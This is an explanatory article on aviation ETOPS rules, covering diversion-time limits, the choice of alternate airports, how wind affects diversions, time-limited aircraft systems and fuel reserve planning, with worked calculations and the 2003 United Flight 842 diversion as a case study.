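# ETOPS: how diversion-time limits, fuel reserves and alternate airports keep airliners within reach of a safe landing

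## The 60-minute rule and the terms it uses

ETOPS, short for extended operations, is the set of aviation rules for flights that go far from any airport where the aircraft could land. It matters most for airliners with two engines, known as twins. Under US rules, a twin must stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the operation. Some twins are now approved to fly more than five hours from an airport, and as a result twins have taken over most long-haul flying.

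The limit is a time because the longer a twin-engine airliner flies on one engine, the more likely that engine is to fail before the aircraft reaches an airport. After losing one engine over an ocean, the aircraft descends to an altitude that the other can sustain and continues at a lower speed. If the second engine also failed, the aircraft would be left gliding over water.

*Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of the rules, describes one such flight. On 17 March 2003, United Airlines Flight 842, a Boeing 777, was crossing the Pacific from Auckland to Los Angeles when the crew received warnings of low oil quantity and then high oil temperature in one engine, where a bearing had failed. They throttled the engine back to idle, then shut it down when the temperature kept rising. The nearest airport, Honolulu, was three hours away. After looking at the weather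 there, the crew chose Kona, also in Hawaii, and landed safely after flying for 177 minutes on one engine against headwinds.

### The default limit

The 60-minute rule is section 121.161 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in the part that covers US airlines. *Subpart H—Aircraft Requirements*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (the eCFR), gives the text in force on 5 August 2026, which the FAA last amended in January 2007. An airline needs the FAA's approval to fly a two-engine jet or turboprop over any route with a point more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport. For passenger aircraft with more than two engines, the limit is 180 minutes. Routes through the polar areas (north of 78° North or south of 60° South) need approval whatever the distance to an airport.

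Both figures assume a one-engine-inoperative cruise speed in standard atmospheric conditions and still air. The airline picks this speed within the aircraft's certified operating limits, and the FAA approves it. The 60-minute limit is therefore a distance. The FAA's advisory circular on how airlines can comply, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), makes clear that a headwind can make the actual diversion longer than the authorised time without breaching the rule.

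The ETOPS limit has always applied over land as well as water, though many people think of it as a rule about oceans. The joke version of the acronym in DeSantis's title fits that misconception. The FAA (2007), in the preamble to the rule that produced the current text, describes the restriction as applying regardless of the terrain below. A desert, an ice cap or a stretch of Siberia can have as few runways as the Pacific. A separate paragraph of the same section requires aircraft on extended overwater flights, except a few old types, to be approved for ditching.

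### Airports, documents and points on the route

An adequate airport is one that an airline may list, with the FAA's approval, because the aircraft can land there within its limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the airport must also either meet federal operating standards, apart from those for rescue and firefighting, or be an active military airfield. A jet meets the landing limits if it can stop within 60 percent of the effective runway length at the weight expected on arrival.

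Weather has little effect on whether an airport is adequate. In a legal interpretation, the FAA (2013) explained that wind counts, so a crosswind beyond the aircraft's limits rules an airport out. A closed airport is not adequate either. A wet or slippery runway, however, does not affect the test. The agency proposed in 1963 to consider runway condition at alternates but decided against it because aircraft seldom land at them.

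An ETOPS alternate is an adequate airport that the airline names in advance for a diversion on the ETOPS part of the flight. The forecast must also be good enough for the whole period in which the aircraft might need to land there, and reports of the airfield's condition must indicate that a safe landing is possible. The airline names these airports in the dispatch release, the document that authorises the flight and sets out its alternates and fuel. *ETOPS Alternate Airports*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the release to list enough of them to keep the aircraft within its authorised diversion time throughout. The list governs only planning, so the captain can still land elsewhere in an emergency.

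A destination alternate is the airport a flight diverts to if it reaches its destination but cannot land there, for example because of fog or a blocked runway. The aircraft itself may be working normally. Flights that always stay near an airport may also need a destination alternate, so the requirement is not specific to ETOPS.

The ETOPS entry point is the first point on the route beyond the threshold, which for a twin is 60 minutes from an adequate airport. Before the aircraft passes it, the airline must review the ETOPS alternates and tell the crew of any change in conditions since departure. If the weather at those airports has fallen below the operating minimums, the flight may not continue past that point as planned.

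The airline first checks the route against adequate airports to determine whether the flight is an ETOPS flight, and only then names ETOPS alternates. The FAA confirmed in its 2013 letter that a twin that never goes beyond 60 minutes can rely, for the purpose of this rule, on an adequate airport whose weather is too poor for an alternate. If the same flight is planned to reach 61 minutes, it needs airports with an acceptable forecast. In either case, the dispatcher, the airline employee who plans and follows the flight from the ground, must tell the captain about weather that may affect safety. The 60-minute test mainly determines which set of rules applies, and does not by itself guarantee that a landing will be possible an hour after an engine fails.

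### From 100 miles to 60 minutes

The idea is nearly as old as federal regulation of flying. According to DeSantis, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 aimed in part to have airports close enough together that an aircraft in trouble could glide to one. In 1935 the Bureau of Air Commerce, a forerunner of the FAA, restricted night flights over rough terrain to multi-engine aircraft that could stay airborne on one engine. From 1936, airlines flying twin-engine piston aircraft had to show that their routes had landing fields at least every 100 miles.

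The rule then switched from a distance limit to a time limit. By 1945 aircraft with two or three engines had to stay within 45 minutes of an adequate airport at normal cruising speed, and in 1953 the regulator set the limit at 60 minutes. The increase in distance was probably smaller than these figures suggest. A later version of the section, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airplane limitations*, measures the hour at cruising speed with one engine out. If the 1953 rule did the same, an aircraft that kept three quarters of its speed after losing an engine could fly equally far from an airport under either limit.

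Piston engines failed often enough to justify caution. DeSantis reports that in 1952 they failed on average once every 4,000 flight hours, and that a double failure occurred once every 8 million hours. An airline with 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would accumulate 500,000 hours annually and could expect a double failure once every 16 years.

A short calculation connects the two rates. Suppose that each engine on a twin fails once in 4,000 hours, independently of the other. One or other of them then fails once in 2,000 hours. If the aircraft needs an hour to reach an airport, the chance that the remaining engine fails on the way is 1 in 4,000. Multiplying the two gives

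1/2,000 × 1/4,000 = 1/8,000,000 per flight hour.

Under these assumptions, doubling the diversion time doubles the risk, and halving the failure rate cuts the risk to a quarter. This arithmetic supports letting aircraft with reliable engines fly farther from an airport. But it depends on the engines failing independently, and they may not if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both.

Adding engines was one way round the problem, but using bigger piston engines didn't help, because they failed more often as their power grew. Jet engines soon proved reliable enough for engineers to calculate that more than one shutdown on a three-engine aircraft was a very remote possibility, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Old Faithful*. In 1964 the FAA exempted three-engine aircraft from the 60-minute limit. The FAA's 2008 circular describes the exemption in those general terms, but the older regulation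 confines it to turbine-powered aircraft, so three-engine piston aircraft stayed under the limit. The section still holds piston airliners to 60 minutes, however many engines they have, unless the FAA authorises more.

Twins were thus the only jets still subject to the US limit. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, allowed them 90 minutes. The US later raised its limit for twins in stages, starting with 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977.

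### Preclude and protect

The FAA sums up the purpose of ETOPS as "preclude and protect", which means preventing the failures that force an aircraft to divert and making sure that any diversion that still happens ends in a safe landing.

Much of the work of preventing diversions takes place on the ground. Manufacturers design and test engines to keep shutdowns rare, and airlines add checks to their normal maintenance. Before an ETOPS flight, for example, a qualified mechanic normally inspects the most important systems and calculates how fast the engines are using oil. The FAA notes that some airlines have had engine shutdowns and diversions because staff serviced fluids improperly or overlooked high consumption. The rules also limit "dual maintenance", meaning work on the same part of both engines during one visit, because a mechanic could repeat the same mistake on both.

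Protective measures are designed on the assumption that some preventive measures will fail. The airline must load enough fuel for a diversion with an engine out or the cabin depressurised. It must also be able to talk to the crew and keep them informed about their alternates. Time-limited systems, such as fire suppression in the cargo hold, must last at least 15 minutes longer than the diversion. On Flight 842, the bearing failed despite the preventive measures, and the crew depended on all the protective ones, including a usable airport other than the nearest one.

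Fires, medical emergencies and losses of cabin pressure can force a diversion even when all engines are running, and extra engines are then of little help. This was the FAA's main argument in 2007 for extending ETOPS to three- and four-engine passenger aircraft beyond 180 minutes. Many of the affected operators and manufacturers objected that 35 years of safe flying had shown such rules to be unnecessary. The FAA replied that the conditions behind that record were changing. Long flights over remote regions were becoming more common, while diversion airfields such as Adak in the Aleutians and Wake Island in the Pacific had lost their military presence. It also cited a Boeing analysis in which 33 of 73 depressurisations in cruise between 1980 and 2000 occurred on aircraft with more than two engines. This supports the FAA's argument that extra engines do not remove the hazard, but the count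 can't be used to compare the risk between types without the hours each type flew. The FAA still exempted cargo aircraft with more than two engines, except on polar routes, because it could not justify the cost.

The safety record of ETOPS flights is very good, though it depends a little on which accidents are counted. DeSantis (2013) concluded that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address, but acknowledged that some might disagree. Among the accidents he excluded was British Airways Flight 38, a Boeing 777 that crashed just short of the runway at Heathrow in 2008 after a blockage in its fuel system. He excluded it because it happened during landing, outside the ETOPS part of the flight. That is correct by definition, but a fuel blockage would also be dangerous two hours from an airport.

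### Two approvals and several authorities

Before an airline can fly beyond the threshold, the FAA normally has to approve the aircraft and the airline separately. For type design approval, the manufacturer shows that a particular combination of airframe and engine is fit for ETOPS, and the FAA approves a document that sets the configuration, maintenance and procedures the combination must have. Operational approval covers the airline, including its maintenance programme, flight planning and crew training. The FAA grants it by amending the airline's operations specifications, which set out what the airline may do. According to the FAA's *N 8900.543*, a notice to its inspectors, these specifications list each ETOPS aircraft by registration number.

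Twins used for ETOPS of no more than 75 minutes are exempt from type design approval, as are passenger aircraft built before 17 February 2015 with more than two engines.

It makes sense to approve the aircraft and the airline separately because the causes of engine failure differ. An engine may fail because of a badly designed bearing, which is a problem for every airline that flies it, or because of careless oil servicing at one airline. When the two limits differ, the lower one applies, so an airline with authority for 120 minutes must plan to 120, even in an aircraft approved for 180.

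The FAA's rules bind US operators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plays the same role in the EU, while ICAO sets international standards that its member states put into national law. One of these standards requires each state to define a threshold for twins. The wording of the US regulation has been stable since 2007, but the related guidance still changes. ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, recorded a revision on 30 September 2025 to the instructions FAA inspectors follow when approving an airline for ETOPS.

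ETOPS originally referred only to twins. When the FAA extended the rules to larger aircraft in 2007, several commenters, including the British regulator, wanted a separate term for those aircraft, LROPS ("long range operations"). The FAA thought two terms for the same kind of flying would confuse people more than one, so it kept the acronym and changed its meaning to "extended operations". ICAO chose a new name, extended diversion time operations (EDTO), which describes what the rules measure. EASA's *NPA 2025-12 (C)* (2025), a proposal to amend the agency's guidance, confirms that the guidance still reserves ETOPS for aircraft with two engines.

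## How a time limit becomes an area of permitted flight

An ETOPS approval gives an airline a limit in minutes, but its dispatchers plan routes on a map. They convert the limit into a distance by multiplying it by the aircraft's one-engine-inoperative speed, then draw a circle of that radius around each adequate airport. An aircraft may fly anywhere inside at least one circle.

Suppose the approved speed is 400 knots, or 400 nautical miles per hour, and the limit is 180 minutes. The radius is then

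400 × 3 = 1,200 nautical miles.

Under the default 60-minute limit, the circle around each adequate airport would have a radius of 400 nautical miles. Tripling the radius makes each circle's area about nine times as large, so a longer limit opens up much more ocean. Strictly, a twin-engine airliner's "ETOPS area of operation" excludes everything within 60 minutes of an adequate airport.

### Fitting a route inside the circles

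The circles have to overlap along the whole route. If a flight passes directly over two airports, their circles, each with a radius of 1,200 miles, meet as long as the airports are no more than 2,400 miles apart. If the airports are 2,600 miles apart, there is a 200-mile gap in the middle. The airline could bend the route towards a third airport or seek a longer limit. A 207-minute limit would increase the radius to 1,380 miles, enough to close the gap.

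Airports away from the track cover less of it. If an airport lies h miles to one side and the circle has radius R, the circle covers a stretch of track measuring

2 × √(R² − h²).

An airport 600 miles to one side of the route therefore covers about 2,080 miles of it instead of 2,400. The aircraft is 90 minutes from the airport even at the closest point.

The airline has some freedom in choosing the speed. A faster speed makes the circles bigger, while a slower one may let the aircraft hold a higher altitude on one engine, which matters over mountains. The speed also affects how much fuel the aircraft must carry for a diversion. The FAA requires an airline to use the same speed to calculate both the area and the fuel in a given region, so the airline cannot claim the largest possible area at a high speed and then plan its fuel at a slower speed that burns less.

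Airlines may also include driftdown, the gradual descent after an engine failure, when calculating how far the aircraft can fly within the time limit. In the thinner air higher up, the aircraft covers more ground at the same indicated airspeed. If it averaged 430 knots during a 30-minute descent and 400 knots afterwards, it would travel 1,215 miles in three hours, 15 more than at a constant 400 knots. The extra distance could be enough to close a narrow gap between circles.

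The map shows where an airline may plan to fly in principle. On the day of a flight, only airports whose weather qualifies them as ETOPS alternates count (AeroSafety World, 2007). If fog rules one out, the airline can't use that airport's circle for that flight.

### Why a diversion may take longer than the limit

The circles assume still air, but a diverting aircraft has to fly through the wind. At 400 knots through the air, a 50-knot headwind cuts its speed over the ground to 350 knots. Covering 1,200 miles then takes

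1,200 ÷ 350 = 3.43 hours, or about 206 minutes.

With a 50-knot tailwind, the same distance would take 160 minutes. The FAA allows the actual diversion to take longer than the authorised time, as long as the flight stays within its authorised area and meets the separate limits on aircraft systems. So the 206-minute diversion can be lawful under a 180-minute approval.

The main advantage of ignoring wind at this stage is that the map stays the same from day to day. The airline can use one distance to plan the route and to work out which approvals it and the aircraft need. If wind counted, a route could be within the limit in summer and outside it in winter, even with the same airports and aircraft. The fuel calculation does include wind, so the aircraft must carry enough fuel for any time that wind adds to a diversion.

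This makes the term "maximum diversion time" misleading. The British regulator and the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which then coordinated European aviation rules, pointed this out when the FAA proposed the term. They wanted to reserve it for the limit of the aircraft's systems in the forecast conditions. The FAA largely agreed, but it kept the term and amended the definition to say that it applied to route planning.

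### The equal-time point

The worst place for an emergency between two airports is generally the equal-time point, where the two airports would take equally long to reach. Before that point, an aircraft can land sooner by turning back, and after it by continuing.

Let D be the distance between the airports and x the distance from the first airport to the equal-time point. Let b be the aircraft's ground speed back to the first airport and f its ground speed forward to the second. The two times are equal when

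x ÷ b = (D − x) ÷ f,

which gives

x = D × b ÷ (b + f).

In still air b and f are the same, so the point is halfway. Now put the airports 2,000 miles apart and add a 50-knot wind blowing from the first towards the second. An aircraft that flies at 400 knots through the air makes 350 knots going back and 450 going forward, so

x = 2,000 × 350 ÷ 800 = 875 miles.

The wind has moved the equal-time point 125 miles from the halfway mark towards the first airport, but the flying time from that point to either airport is still 150 minutes, as in still air. Going back takes 875 ÷ 350 = 2.5 hours, and going forward takes 1,125 ÷ 450 = 2.5 hours. The time is D ÷ (b + f), and b + f stays the same because the wind adds as much to one speed as it takes from the other.

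A steady wind along the route therefore can't by itself push a diversion past the limit if both airports are on the route and usable, and the crew flies to the one it can reach sooner. A diversion could still exceed the limit for other reasons, such as a closed airport or two airports that both lie upwind. If the aircraft in the example faced a 50-knot headwind toward either airport, the time from the equal-time point would rise to 171 minutes. A 50-knot crosswind would add only about a minute.

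The equal-time point also depends on what has gone wrong. With both engines running, an aircraft might divert at 480 knots instead of 400. In the same wind, its equal-time point would be 896 miles from the first airport, 21 miles farther than after an engine failure. In 2007 the FAA described equal-time points as based only on engine failure. In its 2008 circular, however, it told airlines planning flights beyond 180 minutes to check the limits on aircraft systems at the equal-time points for the critical fuel scenario, which may involve a loss of cabin pressure.

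### Systems that run out

Equipment that works only for a limited time sets a second limit on diversions. The best-known example is the cargo hold's fire suppression system, which holds back a fire by releasing an agent whose supply eventually runs out. An aircraft with a fire in its hold must land before then, however reliable its engines are.

Section 121.633 of the US rules sets this limit. For ETOPS of up to 180 minutes, the flight time to an alternate, in still air and at one-engine-inoperative speed, must be at least 15 minutes shorter than the time the most time-limited system can last. An aircraft planned to the full 180 minutes therefore needs systems that last at least 195 minutes. For the 207-minute approval, the FAA's rule states the required 222 minutes directly. The extra 15 minutes allow for holding near the diversion airport, or for abandoning one approach and making another.

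Headwinds can use up this allowance. At 400 knots, a 31-knot headwind stretches a 1,200-mile diversion from 180 minutes to 195, leaving no time for a second approach. In the 206-minute example, a system that lasted 195 minutes would run out 11 minutes before landing.

But a cargo fire doesn't normally stop an engine. At 480 knots on both engines, the aircraft would cover the same 1,200 miles against the same 50-knot wind in 167 minutes. The fire suppression would run out early only if the aircraft had both a fire and an engine failure far from land. An analysis shown to the committee of industry and government experts that advised the FAA on the 2007 rule found this combination extremely improbable at the most critical point of a flight.

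KLM argued that cargo fire suppression was the only time-limited system worth regulating. The FAA disagreed, since an aircraft may have to divert for reasons unrelated to a fire, and required manufacturers to state the limit of the next most restrictive system as well. On some aircraft, fuel capacity may set that limit. The fire limit applies only to holds with active suppression systems. Many freighters have holds where the method of putting out a fire doesn't run out, so those holds have no time limit.

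The FAA acknowledged that it applies the fire-suppression limit inconsistently, to a twin on any ETOPS flight but to a passenger aircraft with three or four engines only when it flies more than 180 minutes from an airport. The agency said that fitting longer-lasting systems to all the larger aircraft would cost far more than the benefit justified. ICAO's standards also bring time-limited systems into planning for larger aircraft, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Standards Document Extended Diversion Time Operations* (2025).

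### What changes beyond 180 minutes

For longer diversions, the FAA kept the still-air map but now requires airlines to correct the flying time for wind and temperature in the check on the aircraft's systems. Temperature matters because a jet at a given Mach number, or fraction of the speed of sound, moves more slowly through cold air.

The check also has two parts. For fire suppression, the airline uses the speed with all engines running, on the assumption that a fire and an engine failure will not coincide. For the most limiting system other than fire suppression, it uses the speed with one engine out. The regulation is somewhat unclear about whether the 15-minute margin applies to the second calculation, but the FAA's circular subtracts it in both.

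An alternate 1,600 nautical miles away is 240 minutes away in still air at a one-engine speed of 400 knots. With both engines running, an aircraft flying at 480 knots into a 50-knot headwind would get there in 223 minutes and, with a 15-minute margin, need at least 238 minutes of fire suppression. On one engine, the same trip would take 274 minutes, so its other systems would have to last 289. The method for shorter flights would require 255 minutes from both, so in this example the longer-range method lowers the fire-suppression requirement by 17 minutes and raises the requirement for other systems by 34.

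Air New Zealand called it unreasonable to adjust the fire-suppression time for wind and temperature, and FedEx and United made similar objections. The FAA replied that airlines already used forecast winds to plan their fuel, and that wind could have a considerable effect over such long distances. The first point is persuasive, since airlines already have the information. The second justifies counting wind on long diversions but doesn't explain why it should start to matter at 180 minutes, since the same headwind lengthens a 179-minute diversion by almost as much as a 181-minute one. The circular even leaves wind out of the systems check for the 207-minute approval, as it does for the shorter ones.

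An airline plans such a route in stages. It first calculates how long a diversion time it needs approval for, assuming still air. If that time exceeds 180 minutes, it repeats the calculation with the expected winds and temperatures, perhaps for each season, to find out how long the aircraft's systems must last. It then checks each flight against the actual forecast. When FedEx, KLM and the airline association IATA asked about headwinds that pushed a flight over the systems limit, the FAA answered that the flight could not proceed on that route. It expected manufacturers to build in more than the minimum 15-minute margin so that this would not happen too often.

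### Named regions and exceptions

An airline with 120- or 180-minute approval may use it anywhere in the world. Above 180 minutes, approval for a twin-engine airplane applies only in named regions. In Appendix P to its airline rules, as of August 2026, the FAA also specifies whether an airline may use the longer time routinely or only as an exception.

| Longest planned diversion | Region | Use |
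|---|---|---|
| 207 minutes | North Pacific | Single flights, when no ETOPS alternate is available within 180 minutes |
| 240 minutes | North Polar Area, the area just north of the North Pacific air routes, and the Pacific north of the equator | Single flights, on the same condition |
| 240 minutes | Southern oceans, including the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the Pacific between the US West Coast and Australia | Routine |
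| More than 240 minutes | Named pairs of cities on southern ocean routes, including across the South Polar Area | Routine, after at least two years of ETOPS at 180 minutes or more, including one at 240 |

Whether a longer limit is for routine or exceptional use broadly depends on how many airports are within reach. The North Pacific usually has alternates within 180 minutes, so an airline needs a longer limit only when these are closed or unsuitable. Parts of the southern oceans have no airport within 180 minutes even when every airport is open, so an exception there would apply to every flight.

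The FAA gives three reasons for tying longer diversion times to particular regions. First, a longer diversion may carry more risk, so airlines shouldn't use more time than a route needs. Second, the agency wants crews to have the widest choice of airports if something goes wrong. Third, if twin-engine airliners could fly four hours from an alternate anywhere, governments might see less need to maintain remote airfields, and the FAA did not want its rules to encourage that.

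For each flight, an airline must make every effort to plan a twin-engine aircraft's route within 180 minutes of an alternate, and should first consider the adequate airports closest to the route. If it plans a longer diversion, it must tell the crew and explain why. The FAA does not always require the shortest diversion, because a more direct route saves money and a slightly more distant airport may be better equipped.

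The British regulator and the JAA objected to regional limits and preferred a general safety standard. Their objection was reasonable, because an aircraft that can safely divert for 240 minutes over the South Pacific is just as capable over the North Pacific. The FAA replied that every approval since 1985 had specified an area as well as an aircraft and a time, but this appeal to precedent is weaker than the arguments in its circular. Regional limits make most sense as a way to stop airlines from using the extra time where they have a closer alternative.

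A longer limit can sometimes make a flight safer, as with the 207-minute approval for the North Pacific. On some days the preferred route there passed closer to airports in northern Russia and the Aleutians, which gave aircraft more places where they might land in an emergency. But these airports did not qualify as ETOPS alternates, and the nearest one that did could be up to 207 minutes away, so a strict 180-minute limit would have ruled out the route. United asked to use the 207-minute limit elsewhere. The FAA refused because the argument depended on the geography of the North Pacific, and because the approval covers aircraft certified for only 180 minutes.

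For this approval, acceptable reasons for an exception include political or military concerns, volcanic activity, temporary problems at an airport and bad weather. In the far north an airline can also cite extreme cold, but only after the FAA has accepted its definition of extreme. An airline can't choose the longer time just because it is convenient, but the FAA says it may use an exception "without limit" whenever the conditions apply, as long as it keeps a record. On a route where winter storms regularly close the alternates, an airline could use the exception routinely for months.

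ETOPS approvals for passenger aircraft with three or four engines have no regional limits, but the airline must name the nearest available alternates and keep the aircraft within 240 minutes of them where possible.

### The limits on Flight 842

United Airlines dispatched Flight 842, the Boeing 777 that diverted to Hawaii in March 2003, under a 180-minute limit, according to Learmount in *Pacific incident was longest ever single-engine diversion*. The airline also had 207-minute approval for its 777s, but kept it for exceptional circumstances.

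Accounts differ on how long the aircraft flew on one engine. DeSantis's figure of 177 minutes is just within the 180-minute limit. Learmount quoted the FAA as saying 190 to 193 minutes and the airline as saying "just over 3h". Aviation Week's *Record Diversion* gave 192 minutes, against strong headwinds, with 255 passengers on board. Some of the difference may be because the sources counted from different moments, since the crew throttled the engine back to idle before shutting it down. The higher figures seem more likely, because two news reports agree on them and one cites the FAA.

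The cause is less disputed. Learmount also pointed to a bearing failure, though only as an early indication. He wrote that the crew shut down the engine after its oil pressure dropped sharply, whereas DeSantis described different warning signs.

United may have kept within the 180-minute limit even though the diversion took 190 minutes or more. If the aircraft was 1,200 miles from Kona when the engine stopped, and flew at 400 knots through the air, an average headwind of 21 to 27 knots would make the diversion take 190 to 193 minutes. If it was 1,100 miles away, a 192-minute diversion would imply a headwind of 56 knots. Either is consistent with the strong headwinds in the press account. We would need the aircraft's position and approved speed to tell whether it was inside its authorised area, and Learmount gives neither.

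The crew's choice of Kona over Honolulu did not necessarily break any rule either. A twin-engine aircraft that loses an engine must land at the suitable airport it can reach soonest, but the captain judges which airports are suitable and may consider weather, terrain and runway condition. Having enough fuel to fly farther would not by itself justify passing a suitable airport that is closer in flying time.

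The crew had no fire to deal with. If one had started when the engine failed, an aircraft that only just met the 180-minute requirement, with 195 minutes of fire suppression, would have had 2 to 5 minutes of suppression left after a diversion of 190 to 193 minutes. That is less than the 15 minutes the margin is meant to provide for holding or a second approach.

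## How much fuel an aircraft must carry

An airport inside the permitted circle is useful only if the aircraft has enough fuel to reach it. Every airline flight carries more fuel than it is expected to burn. ETOPS also requires enough fuel to reach an alternate if the most fuel-intensive of several failures occurs at the worst point of the route.

### Ordinary fuel planning

An airline adds up several amounts of fuel for each flight. Trip fuel takes the aircraft from take-off to landing at its destination in the forecast winds. Contingency fuel covers differences from the plan, such as a stronger headwind, a detour around a storm or a lower altitude than the crew wanted. Alternate fuel covers an abandoned landing at the destination and the flight to the destination alternate. The final reserve, typically 30 minutes of holding for a jet, should still be in the tanks at landing. The aircraft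 also carries fuel for taxiing, and the captain can ask for more. Dagens PS's *Ryanair-plan landade med nästan tomma tankar efter kommunikationsmiss* lists much the same categories in the approved planning system of Malta Air, a Ryanair subsidiary.

The US rules, in sections 121.639 and 121.645 of the Code of Federal Regulations, differ for domestic and international flights. ICAO sets its standard in Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, and EASA's "basic fuel scheme" uses similar figures.

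| | US domestic | US international (jets) | ICAO and EASA basic scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency | No separate amount | 10 percent of the flight time | 5 percent of trip fuel, and at least 5 minutes of holding |
| Alternate, if required | Fuel to the most distant one named | Fuel to the most distant one named | Fuel to the alternate |
| Final reserve | 45 minutes at normal cruise consumption | 30 minutes of holding at 1,500 feet | 30 minutes of holding at 1,500 feet |

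The 45 minutes of fuel on a US domestic flight covers both contingency and final reserve. A separate section requires the airline to allow for forecast winds, expected traffic delays and one missed approach, so a domestic flight carries more fuel than the table shows. The rules adjust the alternate fuel for flights that are allowed to leave without a destination alternate.

A twin-engine airliner that burns 6 tonnes of fuel an hour needs 60 tonnes for a 10-hour flight. (All figures for this aircraft, here and below, are illustrative.) A 10 percent contingency adds 6 tonnes, or an hour of flying, and a 5 percent contingency adds 3 tonnes, or half an hour. The aircraft also needs 3 tonnes to reach an alternate airport and 2.4 tonnes for half an hour of holding, so it must carry 71.4 tonnes with the 10 percent contingency or 68.4 tonnes with the 5 percent one.

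The real gap between the US and ICAO rules is a little smaller, because the US rule uses a percentage of flight time and the ICAO rule uses a percentage of fuel. An aircraft burns less fuel per hour near the end of a flight because it is lighter. If this one burned 5 tonnes an hour by then, ICAO's 3 tonnes would last 36 minutes.

Airlines care about these amounts because it takes fuel to carry fuel. If an aircraft burns fuel equal to 3 percent of any extra weight each hour, loading 3 extra tonnes of fuel means burning about 0.8 tonnes more over 10 hours, or almost 300 tonnes a year on a daily flight. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) said in a report quoted by the NZ Herald that, for this reason, operators try to carry as little fuel as the requirements allow.

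### Cutting contingency fuel

The 10 percent in the US rule is a default, and the same section lets the FAA authorise a different requirement in an airline's operations specifications. One long-standing authorisation applies the 10 percent only to the part of the flight where the crew cannot reliably fix the aircraft's position at least once an hour. In exchange, the airline must carry 45 minutes of fuel at cruise consumption instead of 30 minutes of holding fuel.

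The saving depends on the route. If the twin in the example spends 2 of its 10 hours out of range of position fixes, its contingency fuel drops from 6 tonnes to 1.2 tonnes and its final reserve rises from 2.4 tonnes to 4.5 tonnes, a net saving of 2.7 tonnes. With 6 hours out of range, it would save only 0.3 tonnes.

Airlines can also save contingency fuel by planning the flight in two steps, which US airlines call redispatch. The airline first releases the flight to an airport short of the real destination. If enough fuel remains when the aircraft nears that airport, the airline releases it again to the real destination, with contingency fuel for the remaining leg only. Suppose a 10-hour flight reaches the decision point after 8 hours, with the nearer airport half an hour away. The first plan needs 8.5 hours of fuel plus 51 minutes of contingency, or 561 minutes. The second needs 10 hours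 plus 12 minutes, or 612. The aircraft must satisfy both, so it carries 612 minutes of fuel before adding alternate fuel and final reserve, compared with 660 for a single release. However, a flight that has burned too much fuel by the decision point has to land short of its destination.

A third kind of approval, unlike the other two methods, requires the airline to show that it predicts fuel use well. The FAA can allow a 5 percent contingency if the airline's records of planned and actual fuel use support it, and the airline must keep comparing them afterwards.

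EASA has built this approach into its rules more fully. Since October 2022 it has offered airlines three levels of fuel scheme. The basic scheme uses the 5 percent figure. A "basic scheme with variations" allows specific reductions, for example to 3 percent if a suitable en-route alternate lies in a defined area along the later part of the route. Under an "individual scheme", the airline proposes its own policy. It must measure how safely its current scheme works, show that it has the systems and staff to control its flights, and show through a risk assessment that the new scheme would be as safe. Useful indicators include how often flights use up their contingency fuel and how often they land with less than the final reserve.

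ICAO likewise lets states approve variations in most fuel categories if the operator's risk assessment supports them, but states cannot approve a reduction in the final reserve.

Statistical contingency fuel is one of EASA's permitted variations. The airline records the difference between planned and actual trip fuel for each pair of cities and each aircraft type. It then carries enough contingency fuel to cover the difference seen on a chosen share of past flights. In earlier guidance, EASA suggested using a rolling two years of data and covering 99 percent of flights. It accepted 90 percent for flights of more than two hours with a usable en-route alternate and good landing conditions at the destination, including two separate runways.

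If the plan is right on average, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 percent of trip fuel, then

99 percent coverage: 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5 percent of trip fuel

90 percent coverage: 1.28 × 1.5 = 1.9 percent.

On the 60-tonne trip, these are about 2.1 and 1.2 tonnes, compared with 3 tonnes under the flat 5 percent. An airline with poor forecasts and a standard deviation of 3 percent would need 7 percent for 99 percent coverage, so the method lowers the requirement only for airlines that forecast fuel use accurately.

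With 99 percent coverage, one flight in 100 burns more than its trip and contingency fuel combined and starts on the fuel meant for reaching an alternate. That is acceptable if the flight can then land normally. But a storm can lengthen the trip and close the destination on the same evening, and a database made up mostly of ordinary days may provide little information about such evenings. Data-based cuts are therefore easiest to justify on routes with several dependable airports near the destination.

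### The critical fuel scenario

The fuel categories so far assume that the aircraft is working normally. Before an ETOPS flight, section 121.646 makes the airline calculate how much fuel the aircraft would need to reach an ETOPS alternate after each of these events at the most critical point of the route:

- a rapid loss of cabin pressure (decompression)
- a decompression and an engine failure at the same time
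- an engine failure alone

It must plan for whichever takes the most fuel.

A diversion after an engine failure alone usually needs the least fuel, because the aircraft can keep flying in fairly thin air, perhaps above 20,000 feet. After a decompression it has to descend much lower, because the passengers' oxygen lasts only a short time. Airlines typically plan on 10,000 feet, where people can breathe without masks, although extra oxygen can let an aircraft stay higher. At 10,000 feet the air is much denser and jet engines work less efficiently. The aircraft also flies more slowly, so the diversion takes longer.

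Suppose that the twin is 1,200 nautical miles from its alternate in still air, the edge of a 180-minute circle at 400 knots.

| Failure | Speed | Time | Fuel per hour | Fuel to the alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure alone | 400 knots | 3 h | 5.6 tonnes | 16.8 tonnes |
| Decompression, both engines running | 320 knots | 3 h 45 min | 6.0 tonnes | 22.5 tonnes |
| Decompression and engine failure | 320 knots | 3 h 45 min | 6.4 tonnes | 24.0 tonnes |

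With both engines running, the aircraft burns fuel at the same hourly rate as in normal cruise but covers only 320 miles an hour instead of 480, so it uses 50 percent more fuel per mile. The dead engine in the last row adds drag. On a real aircraft, the order of the last two rows can change with the speeds the airline chooses, which is one reason the rule requires the airline to calculate all three cases.

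The FAA lets airlines assume that a cargo fire and an engine failure will not coincide, but it makes sense to plan for a decompression and an engine failure together because one event can cause both. In 2018 a fan blade broke in an engine of Southwest Airlines Flight 1380, debris shattered a cabin window and the aircraft lost pressure. Multiplying the separate odds of the two failures would greatly understate the risk of both happening together.

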